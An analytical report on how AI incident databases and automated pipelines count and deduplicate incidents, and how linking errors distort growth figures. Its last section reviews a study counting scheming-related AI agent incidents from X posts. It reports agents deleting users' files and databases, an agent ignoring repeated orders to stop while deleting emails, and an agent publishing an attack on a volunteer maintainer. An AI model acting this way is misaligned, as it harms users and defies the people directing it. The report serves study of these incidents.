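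An editor could create three incident IDs by giving each event its own record, or two by making the second event a variant of the first. The editor could also treat the third as a variant, leaving only one ID, which could easily happen if the articles report only that a robotaxi got in the way. Paeth and colleagues describe this problem with accidents involving the same model of vehicle. The reports often lack the technical details to distinguish the causes, and some investigations treat the accidents as a group.

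Editors are therefore supposed to group variants partly by cause, but they often cannot tell what the cause was. Every variant without its own ID lowers a count of events, as a wrong merge would. For a count of causes, grouping the first two obstructions is correct, and only adding the third is a wrong merge.

Many incidents have no software fault to count. In a typical deepfake scam, a criminal uses a program to imitate someone's face or voice, and the program works as its developer intended. Scams and impersonation were the largest of the ten groups in Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026, with 27 of 148 new incidents. Bug trackers are poorly suited to recording such events, because no repair would remove the cause.

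A single event sometimes has several causes. A robotaxi might hit a cyclist because its camera software missed the cyclist and a separate fault delayed the brakes. That would be one incident in the database but two defects for the developer to repair. Dividing the number of incidents by an average number of events per defect would therefore not give a reliable count of defects.

### Campaigns and their component events

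Under the October 2026 guide, a coordinated campaign can be one incident if the sources describe a single operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. An event within the campaign can also be its own incident if it has, for example, a date, victim or consequence that people may want to look up separately. Editors link the two as related incidents and may attach the same report to both.

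Records from before this guide already include both kinds. Paeth and colleagues mention Incident 602, about Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine, and Incident 755, about a deepfake that targeted Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. The deepfake had enough coverage to support its own record. In other cases, journalists had combined many events into one story and left out the details editors would need to separate them.

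Suppose a campaign consists of 50 fake videos, and two of them get enough coverage to be recorded as their own incidents. The database then has three incident IDs, one for the campaign and two for the videos. A count of incident IDs includes those two videos twice and the other 48 only once, as part of the campaign. Removing duplicates doesn't fix this, because the database links the three records as related incidents rather than as duplicates.

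Adding up the reports attached to each incident can also overcount them. If ten articles cover the campaign and four of them also discuss one of the two videos, the total is 14. To find the number of distinct reports, an analyst has to count each report once, however many incidents it supports.

Atherton and McGregor limit this by telling editors not to create an incident for every post, image, transaction or target. But they list the rule about campaigns among the 2026 guide's additions and clarifications. If editors now create separate records for component events more often, the number of incidents could rise even if the number of campaigns stays the same.

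Harm that builds up over years raises the same question. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it is to choose between one incident for the whole scandal and one for each family. The database records it as a single incident, Incident 101, so it adds as much to the count as a robot hitting a bus shelter.

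A long episode also counts in only one year, because editors date an incident by when the harmful event occurred or, for an ongoing episode, when harm first occurred. A campaign that began in 2023 and continued until 2026 would appear only in the 2023 total, unless a later event within it had its own record.

### Merging company and product names

The database also has to remove duplicates among the names in its records. An "entity" is a person, organisation, product or group involved in an incident, and each entity has a page that lists its incidents. If some editors enter "Example Robotics" and others "Example Robotics Inc.", the company's incidents are split between two pages.

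Editors can merge the two records with a tool. They choose which record to keep, and the tool moves all references from the duplicate to that record, deletes the duplicate, and redirects its old number to the record they kept. The tool also suggests possible duplicates based on similar names. Editors need to check these suggestions because a company and its product can have nearly identical names, as can two countries' education ministries.

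A wrong entity merge in the AI Incident Database is hard to repair because editors cannot reverse it through the ordinary interface. Separating the records may require work on the underlying database. In Bugzilla, by contrast, a developer can change the link from a duplicate to its master. Atherton and McGregor tell editors who find a bad merge to stop and preserve the affected records, because creating new entities to replace the lost ones could make the damage worse.

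Merging entities does not change the total number of incidents, but it can change the number for a particular company. Suppose the page for "Example Robotics" lists 40 incidents and the page for "Example Robotics Inc." lists 15, with five on both. After a merge, the surviving page lists 50, so a chart of the company's incidents would rise by ten even though no new incidents had occurred.

Wrongly merging a parent company with a subsidiary could have the same effect, because the parent would appear to be responsible for the subsidiary's incidents as well. Editors also sometimes add categories, such as "Automated driving system developers", to old records or remove them, which affects comparisons. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to record the date they obtained the data if they use these counts.

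### Growth of the database

The first public figures after the database introduced variants were approximate, and later ones are not all measured the same way. The most recent total for reports comes from *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk given on 14 May 2026.

| Date | Reports | Incidents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Over 2,000 | Over 300 | McGregor and colleagues |
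| 2024 | Over 3,000 | Over 750 | Paeth and colleagues |
| October 2024 | 3,805 | 815 | Russo and colleagues |
| May 2026 | 6,173 | At most 1,470 | McGregor for reports, Atherton for incidents |

The October 2024 figures exclude issues, but the 6,173 reports in May 2026 may include some. The 1,470 figure is the highest incident ID assigned by the end of April. The true number of incidents could be lower, because editors can retire an incident ID and redirect it to another, or remove an incident if the evidence no longer supports that AI was involved.

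The highest report number is an even less reliable guide to the total number of reports. By September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page showed Incident 1697 and a report numbered 7977. If 7977 were the total, the database would have gained about 1,800 reports in four months, compared with about 2,400 in the previous 18 months. More likely, the numbering has gaps or includes entries that McGregor did not count.

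The database has been adding incidents faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 new IDs for August to October 2025. The February 2026 roundup lists 108 for the next three months, the May 2026 roundup lists 109, and the August 2026 roundup lists 148.

These figures count incidents by when editors added them, not when they happened. From February to April 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for older incidents that the database had missed. A similar search a few months later produced a large group of incidents from Kosovo, many involving fake election videos. Atherton warns that such groups partly reflect what the editors chose to research, so they do not measure how often harm occurred in a country or during those three months.

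### How the AI Index uses the count

The best-known use of these numbers is in the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, an increase of 55%. Before 2022, the annual number stayed below 100.

Stanford HAI uses the AI Incident Database as its main source because it considers the database reliable and its records stable. Human editors check each submission, which improves quality but slows additions. Coverage favours English-language media and prominent events. The AI Index also shows much higher figures from the OECD's automated monitor.

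The individual records may be stable, but Stanford HAI notes that annual totals for past years continue to change. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the series, has the same warning. This suggests that the AI Index groups incidents by the year of the event, so editors can still add to the total for 2025.

The AI Index came out in April 2026, before the incidents in Atherton's August roundup entered the database. Of the 122 incidents numbered 1471 to 1592, 37 have dates in 2025 and four in 2024. If editors removed none of the earlier incidents, the totals would now be at least 399 for 2025 and at least 237 for 2024, and the increase between the two years would be 68% instead of 55%.

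The latest year in such a series is therefore probably less complete than earlier ones, which makes growth look slower than it will after later additions. But if editors search more thoroughly or journalists pay more attention to AI, the database will record a larger share of events, and the incident count can rise even if harm doesn't.

Press coverage also sometimes fails to distinguish reports from incidents. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that "reports of AI-related incidents" rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, then that "incidents" in the first ten months of 2025 had passed the total for 2024. The database counts the two separately. A widely covered event can add dozens of reports but only one incident, so the two can grow at different rates.

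### Matching new reports to known incidents by machine

Editors still decide by hand which incident a report belongs to. Russo and colleagues tested whether a program could help by ranking the known incidents for each new report. They removed issues from the October 2024 snapshot and used 75% of the remaining data for training, 12.5% for tuning and 12.5% (475 reports) for the final test.

The program combines the report's title and text and removes common words, then does the same with each incident's title and description. It ranks the incidents by similarity to the report, and an editor would choose from the list.

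Russo and colleagues compared seven methods of three kinds. The first is word search with BM25, alone or with extra search queries generated by the language model T5. The second is cross-encoders, which process the report and an incident together and score the pair. The third is sentence transformers, which convert each text separately into a list of numbers, as Siamese Pair does for bug reports. Russo and colleagues trained the cross-encoders and sentence transformers further on reports from the database.

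The table shows how often the right incident was among the first three or ten results.

| Method | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| BM25 with T5 | 70.4% | 79.0% |
| Cross-encoder, quora-roberta-base | 51.3% | 74.1% |
| Cross-encoder, ms-marco-MiniLM-L4-v2 | 66.6% | 83.7% |
| Sentence transformer, multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| Sentence transformer, all-mpnet-base-v2 | 98.0% | 98.9% |
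| Sentence transformer, multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1 | 98.2% | 99.0% |

All three sentence transformers did far better than the other methods. Russo and colleagues also measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of a score that is 1 if the right incident is ranked first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. The best model averaged 0.963 over the first three places. Together with the 98.2% in the table, this means it ranked the right incident first for about 94% to 95% of reports.

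With report titles alone, the best model ranked the right incident in its top three only 77.2% of the time. With the text, the figure was 98.9% for reports shorter than the median. It was slightly lower for the others, at 97.3%, possibly because long articles include material about other events.

Russo and colleagues then trained the best model on increasing numbers of reports, adding them in order of date. The model ranked the right incident in the first three places 92.1% of the time with 571 reports and 95.3% with 2,855, but the figure fell to 88.3% with 1,713. The final figure is below the 98.2% in the main test, and Russo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

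Even the best scores would leave some error in the count. If an editor looked only at the first three results and created a new incident whenever the right one was missing, 1.8% of the snapshot's 2,990 redundant reports would become extra incidents. That would be about 54, or 7% of the true total. In practice, editors would probably find some of the missing matches by searching for names and places.

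The test may also have been easier than real use. Editors write an incident's description from its reports, and an incident may have only one. If that report was in the test, the program had to match it to a description that an editor had written from it. In real use, the program has to match a new article to a description that editors wrote without it. Other reports of the same incident may also have been in the training data.

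More seriously, every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the test didn't measure whether the program could recognise a new event. The usual scores for duplicate bug-report detectors have the same limitation. A program that always linked a report to the first result would be right for about 95% of the reports in this test, but in use it would merge every new event into an old incident.

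Each of the 815 incidents in the snapshot must have had a first report, so first reports make up about 21% of the total, too many to ignore. To measure how well the program handles new events, researchers could hide some incidents completely, submit their reports and count how often the program correctly finds no match. They would also need to set a minimum score for suggesting a link.

Russo and colleagues describe the system as a tool to assist editors, and had not tried it in the database's workflow. The tool uses only the text, not the tags for companies and systems. Those tags could help with cases such as the two delivery robots in Chicago, whose reports share a city, a type of machine and a damaged bus shelter but belong to different incidents.

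## Grouping news articles into AI incidents by machine

The AI Incident Database had at most 1,470 incidents at the end of April 2026, and an editor had checked each one. Projects that use programs to group articles list far more, about 9,000 incidents in one dataset and more than 54,000 in another. Much of the difference comes from wider searches and looser definitions, but some comes from programs splitting articles about one event into several groups.

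### The OECD monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which has used language models to sort news since November 2024. Its total includes incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which AI could plausibly lead to harm.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, to cluster articles about the same event. The monitor takes the clusters tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem unrelated to harm, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The two models then classify each article in the same way, and the cluster gets the label most common among its articles.

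Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary for the cluster from three of its articles. The monitor finds the ten existing entries with the closest summaries, and o3-mini judges whether the new cluster belongs with any of them. If o3-mini finds no match, the monitor creates a new entry. A duplicate entry therefore appears when Event Registry splits the articles about one event into two clusters and o3-mini fails to match the second cluster to the first one's entry.

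This is most likely when the articles are far apart in time. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) expects this to affect the count, because articles about an incident often appear months or years later. Comparing summaries could still match some of these articles to the original event, but an article about a lawsuit may read differently from one about the death that led to it.

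For example, the monitor has an entry from 10 November 2026 on Australia's plan to create an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a government website in June. It labels the entry an incident because the breach caused harm. An editor at the AI Incident Database would normally attach such an announcement to the record of the breach. If the monitor already had an entry for the breach, it now counts the breach twice.

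The time limit does not explain every duplicate. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has two entries dated 4 December 2026, "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off". Both describe bitcoin's price falling below $50,000 on fears that AI could help break its encryption. An entry from the next day has the opposite problem, combining Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot, proposed Chinese rules on emotional attachment to robots, and military robots from the Chinese company Norinco. These may come from one round-up article, but the monitor counts them as a single hazard.

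The total grew from about 18,935 in mid-November 2026 to about 19,660 in early December, or roughly 30 a day. The OECD's methodology page gives both 10 and 30 as the daily average, and the recent growth fits the higher figure. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in the spring, the monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Quoting the combined total as the number of incidents would have overstated that number by 58%.

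Mengesha and colleagues also tested how much duplicates affect the count of one type of incident, US cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They searched the monitor and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, an apparent rise of almost tenfold. Many entries were about lawsuits over earlier deaths or were general stories about how chatbots respond to such conversations. After the researchers removed the general stories and the duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

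They do not say how many of the 81 discarded entries were duplicates, so we can't calculate a duplicate rate for the monitor. But both kinds of entry made the growth look much faster. In the AI Incident Database, the same question produced 2 matches for 2024, both individual cases. It produced 12 for 2025, of which 6 were individual cases and the rest were safety tests or general stories. Individual cases therefore tripled in both databases, although the numbers are too small to be strong evidence.

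Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound on harm, since so much harm goes unreported. That seems right for this question, because they estimate that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2025, and a lower bound of either 3 or 77 is far below that. The difference between 3 and 77 does matter a good deal to someone who uses the monitor to see which harms are growing.

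### RiskNet

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped a much larger set of articles and measured the errors. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who tested bug-report detectors.) The team started with about 683 million news records, most of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Keyword searches and a language model reduced these to 777,100 reports about AI risks, of which 264,776 described a specific event. Two thirds of these event reports came from one commercial collection of Chinese news.

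A report counts as describing a specific event only if it identifies the main actor, the type of incident, the AI system, and a time or place. This filter removes vague articles, which could otherwise match many different incidents and join them together. It also removes some reports that do describe specific events, and kept only 76% of them in a hand-labelled sample. If the filter drops the only article about an incident, that incident is not counted.

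The remaining reports form about 35 billion pairs, too many to compare, so RiskNet uses two searches to find candidate matches for each report. One compares the full text, and the other compares only the facts that a language model has extracted, such as the people involved, the AI system, the cause and the result. The second search ignores background, which may differ between two newspapers' accounts of the same crash. Each search returns the 150 closest reports, so no report has more than 300 candidates.

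A classifier then estimates the probability that two reports describe the same incident. It checks whether the reports agree on seven categories, such as the type and severity of harm, and measures the similarity of ten text fields, such as the cause and the result. A neural network also compares the text fields in more detail. RiskNet links two reports if the probability is at least 20%. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on reports that the curators of two incident databases had already grouped, and used similar reports of different incidents as counterexamples.

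The classifier was 96.3% accurate on 244,489 test pairs, but a program that called every pair different would have been 96.2% accurate, because fewer than 4% of the pairs matched. The classifier linked 14,959 pairs with a precision of 50.6%, so about 7,570 links were right and 7,390 were wrong. Its recall was 82.2%, which implies that about 9,200 pairs matched in total.

Almost as many links were wrong as right, so joining reports through chains would merge many unrelated incidents. The test set has 351 incidents and about 21 false links per incident, far more than the one per defect at which groups began to merge in the earlier example. When Zhang and colleagues tried chaining on the full data, more than 260,000 of the 264,776 reports ended up in one group.

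They prevented this with a complete-link rule, which lets a report join a group only if the classifier has linked it to every report already there. If the classifier links A to B and B to C, but not A to C, one of the three stays out. A single false link can still join two ungrouped reports, but it cannot join two large groups.

The rule produced 54,386 incidents, averaging 4.87 reports each. About 79% of the reports therefore repeated an incident already counted, the same share as in the AI Incident Database. Almost 30% of the incidents have only one report.

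The complete-link rule also splits real incidents, because one missed link is enough to keep a report out. If the classifier finds each true link with a probability of 82.2%, independently of the others, an incident with n reports stays whole with a probability of

0.822^(n(n − 1)/2).

If misses were independent, the chance of matching every pair of reports on an incident would be 82% for two reports, 56% for three and 14% for five, which form ten pairs. Real misses are not independent, since one oddly written article may fail to match all the others, so fewer incidents will split than under independence. But incidents with more reports still have more chances to split.

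On the test set, RiskNet produced 476 groups for the 351 incidents, 36% too many, but the groups scored 0.895 out of 1 on the main measure of quality. Zhang and colleagues calculated this score by matching each true incident with at most one group, measuring how well the two overlapped, and averaging over the true incidents, which leaves out surplus groups. For example, if RiskNet splits an incident with ten reports into groups of nine and one, the larger group still scores 2 × 9 / (10 + 9) = 0.95, but the incident is counted twice. RiskNet's groups therefore keep most of the articles about an incident together but give a poor count of incidents.

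The test set is not a good enough guide to the full data to justify dividing 54,386 by 1.36, which would give about 40,000 incidents. Its incidents come from curated databases and generally have fewer reports, so the complete-link rule probably splits incidents in the full data more. But the full data also have about 43 times as many reports as the benchmark from which the test set came, so they must contain many more similar but distinct events that could be wrongly merged. Zhang and colleagues expect only a small number of groups to be wrongly split or joined, which is hard to reconcile with an excess of 36%.

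The largest group has 151 reports, exactly one report plus the 150 candidates that each search returns. This suggests that the limit split the most widely reported incidents into separate groups. Zhang and colleagues chose 150 because even large incidents in the training data rarely had more than 40 or 50 reports, but an incident that makes the news around the world can have many more.

### Pooling three databases into 9,001 incidents

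An analyst can also combine existing databases and remove the duplicates. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did this in *Whose Risks Count?* to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They combined the OECD monitor with two databases whose editors select incidents by hand, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 2,872 come from the two curated databases and 6,129 only from the OECD monitor.

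They first joined entries that shared an article's web address or an AI Incident Database number. A language model then screened the OECD entries that no curated record covered and kept only those in which AI contributed to actual harm. Next, a program clustered entries if they were dated within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries shared enough distinctive words. The language model received each cluster as a numbered list and divided it into incidents.

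The model is instructed to group lawsuits, fines and recalls with the original event, and to keep different events of the same kind apart. If it is unsure, it must keep the entries separate, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident".

That reasoning suits a study that compares each incident with a company's filings, where wrongly merging two events removes one of them, which is worse than giving one event double weight. For a count, the two errors are equally large, so a model that leaves articles separate whenever a match is uncertain will overcount incidents.

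The final check also favors keeping incidents separate. The model rechecks pairs of curated records that might match and pairs of groups that the clustering may have separated. If it judges a pair to be the same, two more runs judge the pair without access to the first answer, and the majority of the three decides. If it judges the pair to be different, there are no more runs.

If the model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and its runs are independent, two different incidents are merged only 1.9% of the time, because the first run and at least one of the other two must be wrong. But the first run misses 10% of true matches and the extra runs reject another 0.9%, so slightly more are missed than with a single run. If all pairs had received three runs, both error rates would have been 2.8%. The extra runs probably help less than this, because runs of the same model on the same text tend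 to repeat each other's mistakes.

Neither the methods section nor the grouping instructions give the number of entries that went into the pool. If the OECD monitor was already growing by 30 incidents and hazards a day, it alone must have had about 17,000 by early September. The 6,129 incidents found only in the OECD monitor are about 36% of that. The rest were hazards, failed the screening, matched a curated record or duplicated another OECD entry, so the drop from 17,000 to 6,129 does not show how many were duplicates.

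The earlier *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) uses the same three databases without grouping their entries. It treats each entry as one observation, for a total of 9,705 observations, of which 7,027 come from the OECD monitor. An event in all three databases therefore appears three times. That does little harm in a study of how organisations respond to incidents, but 9,705 would be a poor estimate of the number of incidents. The later total of 9,001 is smaller even though the databases had grown in the meantime.

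Allmendinger and colleagues compared the language model's labels with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents. The two agreed closely on matters such as the type of harm and the company responsible (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.92). They also had a second model label a tenth of the incidents. Both checks came after the grouping, and someone who labels one incident at a time cannot tell whether another record describes the same event. High agreement on the labels is therefore not evidence that the count of 9,001 is correct.

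A person could check the grouping by searching for missed matches to a sample of the 9,001 incidents, as in a bug tracker, and by reading the entries in some of the larger groups to find wrong merges.

A person can check every proposed link in a smaller dataset. A curator did so for *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. This would be impractical for RiskNet's 264,776 reports.

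### What each design choice does to the count

A short time window raises the incident count because the program never compares articles published further apart than the window. Suppose a newspaper reports a robotaxi crash on the day it happens and adds details three days later. A regulator opens an investigation on day 30, and a victim sues on day 120. If the program joins all coverage that falls within its window, a four-day window produces three incidents, a 45-day window produces two, and no time limit produces one.

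A long window makes a program more likely to merge separate incidents. If another robotaxi from the same company crashes on day 40, a program with a 45-day window may take the report for an update on the first crash, while a program with a four-day window never compares the two. *Scheming in the wild*, a study of posts on X, uses a 60-day window. No single window suits every kind of incident, because a scam may repeat every week while a lawsuit over one death can last for years.

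Allmendinger and colleagues' data suggest that 45 days is often too short. When they knew both when the harm began and the date in the database, the database date was a median of 117 days later. The AI Incident Database dates its records by the event and the OECD monitor by the article, so two records of one event can easily be dated months apart. Some of these records are joined anyway because they share a link to an article, and the final check may rejoin others.

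The similarity threshold also determines which entries the language model compares. Allmendinger and colleagues use cosine similarity with the word weights described earlier for bug reports. This similarity is 0 if two texts share no words and 1 if their weighted words are the same. If two summaries each have ten distinct words of equal weight, the similarity is the number of shared words divided by ten. The clustering threshold of 0.2 then corresponds to two shared words, and the 0.3 threshold for pairs of curated records to three.

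These thresholds are low, which makes sense when a language model checks the pairs afterwards. Raising them would give the model fewer pairs to check but miss more duplicates, especially where one article names the victim and another names only the company. With lower thresholds, the model could find more true matches but would also have more chances to make wrong ones. RiskNet's threshold of 0.20 is similarly low, but it applies to the classifier's final probability. Raising it would remove wrong links but cause the complete-link rule to split more incidents.

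The OECD monitor checks a new article against the ten most similar entries, instead of all entries above a similarity threshold. Ten may have been enough when the monitor had a few thousand entries. Now that it has nearly 20,000, a new article about a chatbot lawsuit may resemble more than ten older entries about other chatbot lawsuits, and the entry for the same lawsuit may not be among the ten checked. Word search had the same problem in OpenOffice's bug tracker, where it found fewer duplicates as the tracker grew. The share of the monitor's entries that are duplicates could therefore rise over time, which would exaggerate the growth in incidents.

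Protecting curated records limits the damage a program can do. When the language model divides a cluster, it may attach an OECD entry to a curated incident but may not merge two curated incidents. For example, a program could easily mistake the two delivery robot crashes in Chicago for one, but protection keeps them separate unless the later pair check finds them to be the same in at least two of three runs.

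The same protection can also leave duplicates unmerged. If the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC recorded the same crash from different articles, only the pair check can join the two records.

Protection does not cover the 6,129 incidents found only in the OECD monitor, which are 68% of the total. If 5% of them were duplicates, the total of 9,001 would be about 4% too high. If the program had split them as often as RiskNet split its test incidents, only about 4,500 of them would be distinct, and the total would be 22% too high. The true overcount could lie outside this range because the two pipelines work differently.

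### Why news coverage inflates some kinds of incident more

An incident with a single article cannot be counted twice. One with 40 articles offers 39 opportunities for a missed merge. If a program gives a share u of redundant articles their own incidents, an incident with n articles is counted, on average,

1 + u(n − 1)

times. The table applies this to three kinds of harm with invented numbers. Each has 100 true incidents, and the program misses 5% of redundant articles.

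| Kind of incident | Articles per incident | Redundant articles | Extra incidents | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair credit scores | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wrongful arrests | 5 | 400 | 20 | 120 |
| Deaths after chatbot use | 41 | 4,000 | 200 | 300 |

All three harms are equally common, but the chart would show three times as many deaths as unfair credit scores. The program is equally accurate for each kind, so a single error rate for the whole dataset would not reveal the problem. RiskNet's complete-link rule widens the difference, because an incident with many reports is more likely to be split.

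The number of entries also depends on how long the coverage lasts. Event Registry may group forty articles from one day into one cluster, but four articles spread over a year can become four entries in the OECD monitor. Deaths and serious injuries tend to lead to lawsuits, investigations and settlements, each of which brings new coverage. This probably explains part of the drop from 77 entries to three cases in the self-harm example.

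The incidents most likely to be counted twice are also the most likely to enter a database. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of sudden, dramatic harm that clearly involves AI and affects English-speaking people with the means to speak out, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving car. They expect poor coverage of slow or scattered harm, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English. Missed merges therefore widen the gap in incident counts that uneven reporting has already created.

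Editors at the AI Incident Database observed in 2026 that the same kind of deepfake scam appears in many countries, each time with someone familiar to local people. Two reports can therefore use almost the same words about different victims, and a program may mistakenly merge them. A program may also mistakenly split one large scam into several incidents when it uses a famous person's face and newspapers cover it for weeks.

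Names often help to tell such cases apart, but many reports lack them. Deliberate misuse accounts for 3,828 (43%) of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. For 1,706 of these, the records name no organisation that provided or used the AI system. The instruction to keep uncertain cases apart would therefore leave more duplicates among scams than among, say, Tesla crashes, where the company is almost always known.

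Changes in coverage can also look like changes in harm. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and finds that some gain a larger share of coverage over time, some lose it, and others get attention only occasionally. If the wrongful arrests in the table attracted nine articles each next year instead of five, their count would rise 17%, from 120 to 140, even though the number of arrests had not changed.

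The OECD also shows incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI news events, and by that measure they have fallen. This adjusts for the growth of AI news, but not for incidents that appear more than once or for some kinds of harm getting more articles than others. An analyst could check for duplicates by separately counting incidents with one article, those with two to five, and so on. If a kind of harm grows only among incidents with many articles, the growth may come from coverage of single incidents being split across several entries, and someone should read the entries before reporting it.

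## Counting scheming-related incidents from posts on X

AI agents, which can edit files or send email on a user's behalf, often fail in ways too minor for the news, but users post screenshots of these failures on social media. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, counts incidents from such posts on X. Its data run from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, with 65 incidents in the first 32 days and 319 in the last 32. One event can produce more than a hundred posts, so the accuracy of this 4.9-fold rise depends on merging duplicates correctly.

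The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from those of the AI system's users or developers. Its count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned. For example, an agent that openly deletes a user's files against instructions can count.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts and was instructed to keep borderline ones. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts, including the text in screenshots, and scored each from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behaviour is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error.

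| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts found by the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Incidents after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

The total depends more on the minimum score than on how posts are merged. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so requiring a 6 would leave 182. To check the scores, two experts rated 52 posts. Opus agreed with their consensus slightly more (a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.77) than they agreed with each other (0.70). This test did not cover the links between posts.

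### How the study merges duplicate posts

In the first stage, a program compares the language model's short summaries of the behaviour in each post. It gives rarer words and two-word phrases more weight, as in bug-report search, and joins two groups of posts if the average similarity between them is at least 0.45, or about five shared terms out of ten. Because the program averages over all pairs, one misleading match cannot join two large groups. This stage reduced the 895 posts to 809 groups.

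People also describe the same event in very different words, so the second stage searches the posts for 20 product and company names and a set of actions, such as deleting data or ignoring instructions. It merges two groups if they share a name and an action, all their posts fall within a 60-day period, and their average similarity is at least 0.15 (one or two shared terms out of ten). This produced 119 merges and left 690 groups.

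The second stage allows chaining, and the 60-day limit applies to each link between groups but not to the whole chain. For example, posts from 1 December, 15 January and 1 March could end up together because each is 45 days from the next, even though the first and last are 90 days apart.

In the third stage, the researchers reviewed every group with three or more posts. They call this a manual review of 14 viral incidents, but their appendix lists only 12 groups and names Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for the review. One group contained six posts about Claude deleting data, each concerning a different user. One user had lost a mobile app's folder, another a database and a third the contents of a Downloads folder. The review split this group into six incidents. It also split a group of five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents.

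The review also merged two groups about one agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. After a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected the agent's code, the agent published a blog post attacking the volunteer. Together, the three corrections raised the count by eight, to 698 incidents.

Some errors probably remain. The appendix describes one of the five Replit posts as a later report of a database deletion already in the group, and another as a follow-up to a deleted codebase. Each still counts as its own incident. By contrast, 11 posts about Claude deleting a user's home directory count as one incident although they span 90 days. In other groups, the researchers treated a span of more than 60 days as a sign of chaining. If all 11 posts described different events, the total would be ten too low.

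Nobody reviewed the groups with only two posts. If the appendix lists every larger group, there are 45 such pairs, and 644 incidents have one post each. Even if all 45 pairs were wrong merges, the total would rise by only 45, to 743.

### Whether linking errors could explain the rise

Merging accounts for all 197 posts removed from the count (86 + 119 − 8 = 197). The study's methods section also mentions removing incidents that occurred in experiments, but according to the appendix, all 895 posts were already labeled as real-world cases.

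Even if all 197 removals were mistakes and all those posts came from the first month, that month would have 65 + 197 = 262 incidents, still fewer than the 319 in the last month.

The dates rule out even this case, because most of the removed posts came from the last month. In late February, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails from a user's inbox and ignored repeated orders to stop. Merging the 112 posts about this event removed 111, and merging the matplotlib posts, also from February, removed another five. That leaves at most 81 removed posts that could belong to the first month, which would bring it to 146 incidents. The last month would still have 2.2 times as many.

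Missed merges could also create a false rise. If a later count is r times an earlier one, and the earlier one is correct, the rise disappears only if missed duplicates make up this share of the later count:

1 − 1/r.

For missed duplicates to explain the whole rise from 65 to 319 incidents, 254 of the 319 (80%) would have to be duplicates. The merging removed between 116 and 197 duplicates from the last month, so it would have had to miss more than half of that month's duplicates and none of the first month's. The researchers made spot checks but did not measure how many duplicates they had missed. Still, an error that large and one-sided seems very unlikely.

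Merging probably made the growth look slightly smaller. If the other 81 removed posts were spread evenly over the five months, the number of posts scoring 5 or more rose from about 82 to about 452, or 5.5-fold.

### Counts since March

The centre now publishes regular counts through its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) that the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June, 306 in July, and 1,664 in total by 9 August.

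Linking errors could explain this rise more easily than the earlier one. Missed duplicates would have to make up 48% of July's incidents to erase it, compared with 80% for the last month of the study. Although 48% is a large share, one viral event with badly merged posts could account for a good part of the increase.

The doubling in July also followed a large drop. The observatory's daily average fell from a peak of 10.5 incidents in March to about 5.3 in June, then rose to 11.3 in the 30 days to 7 August, only 8% above the March peak. If 7% of the incidents in the August figure were missed duplicates, there would be no rise since March.

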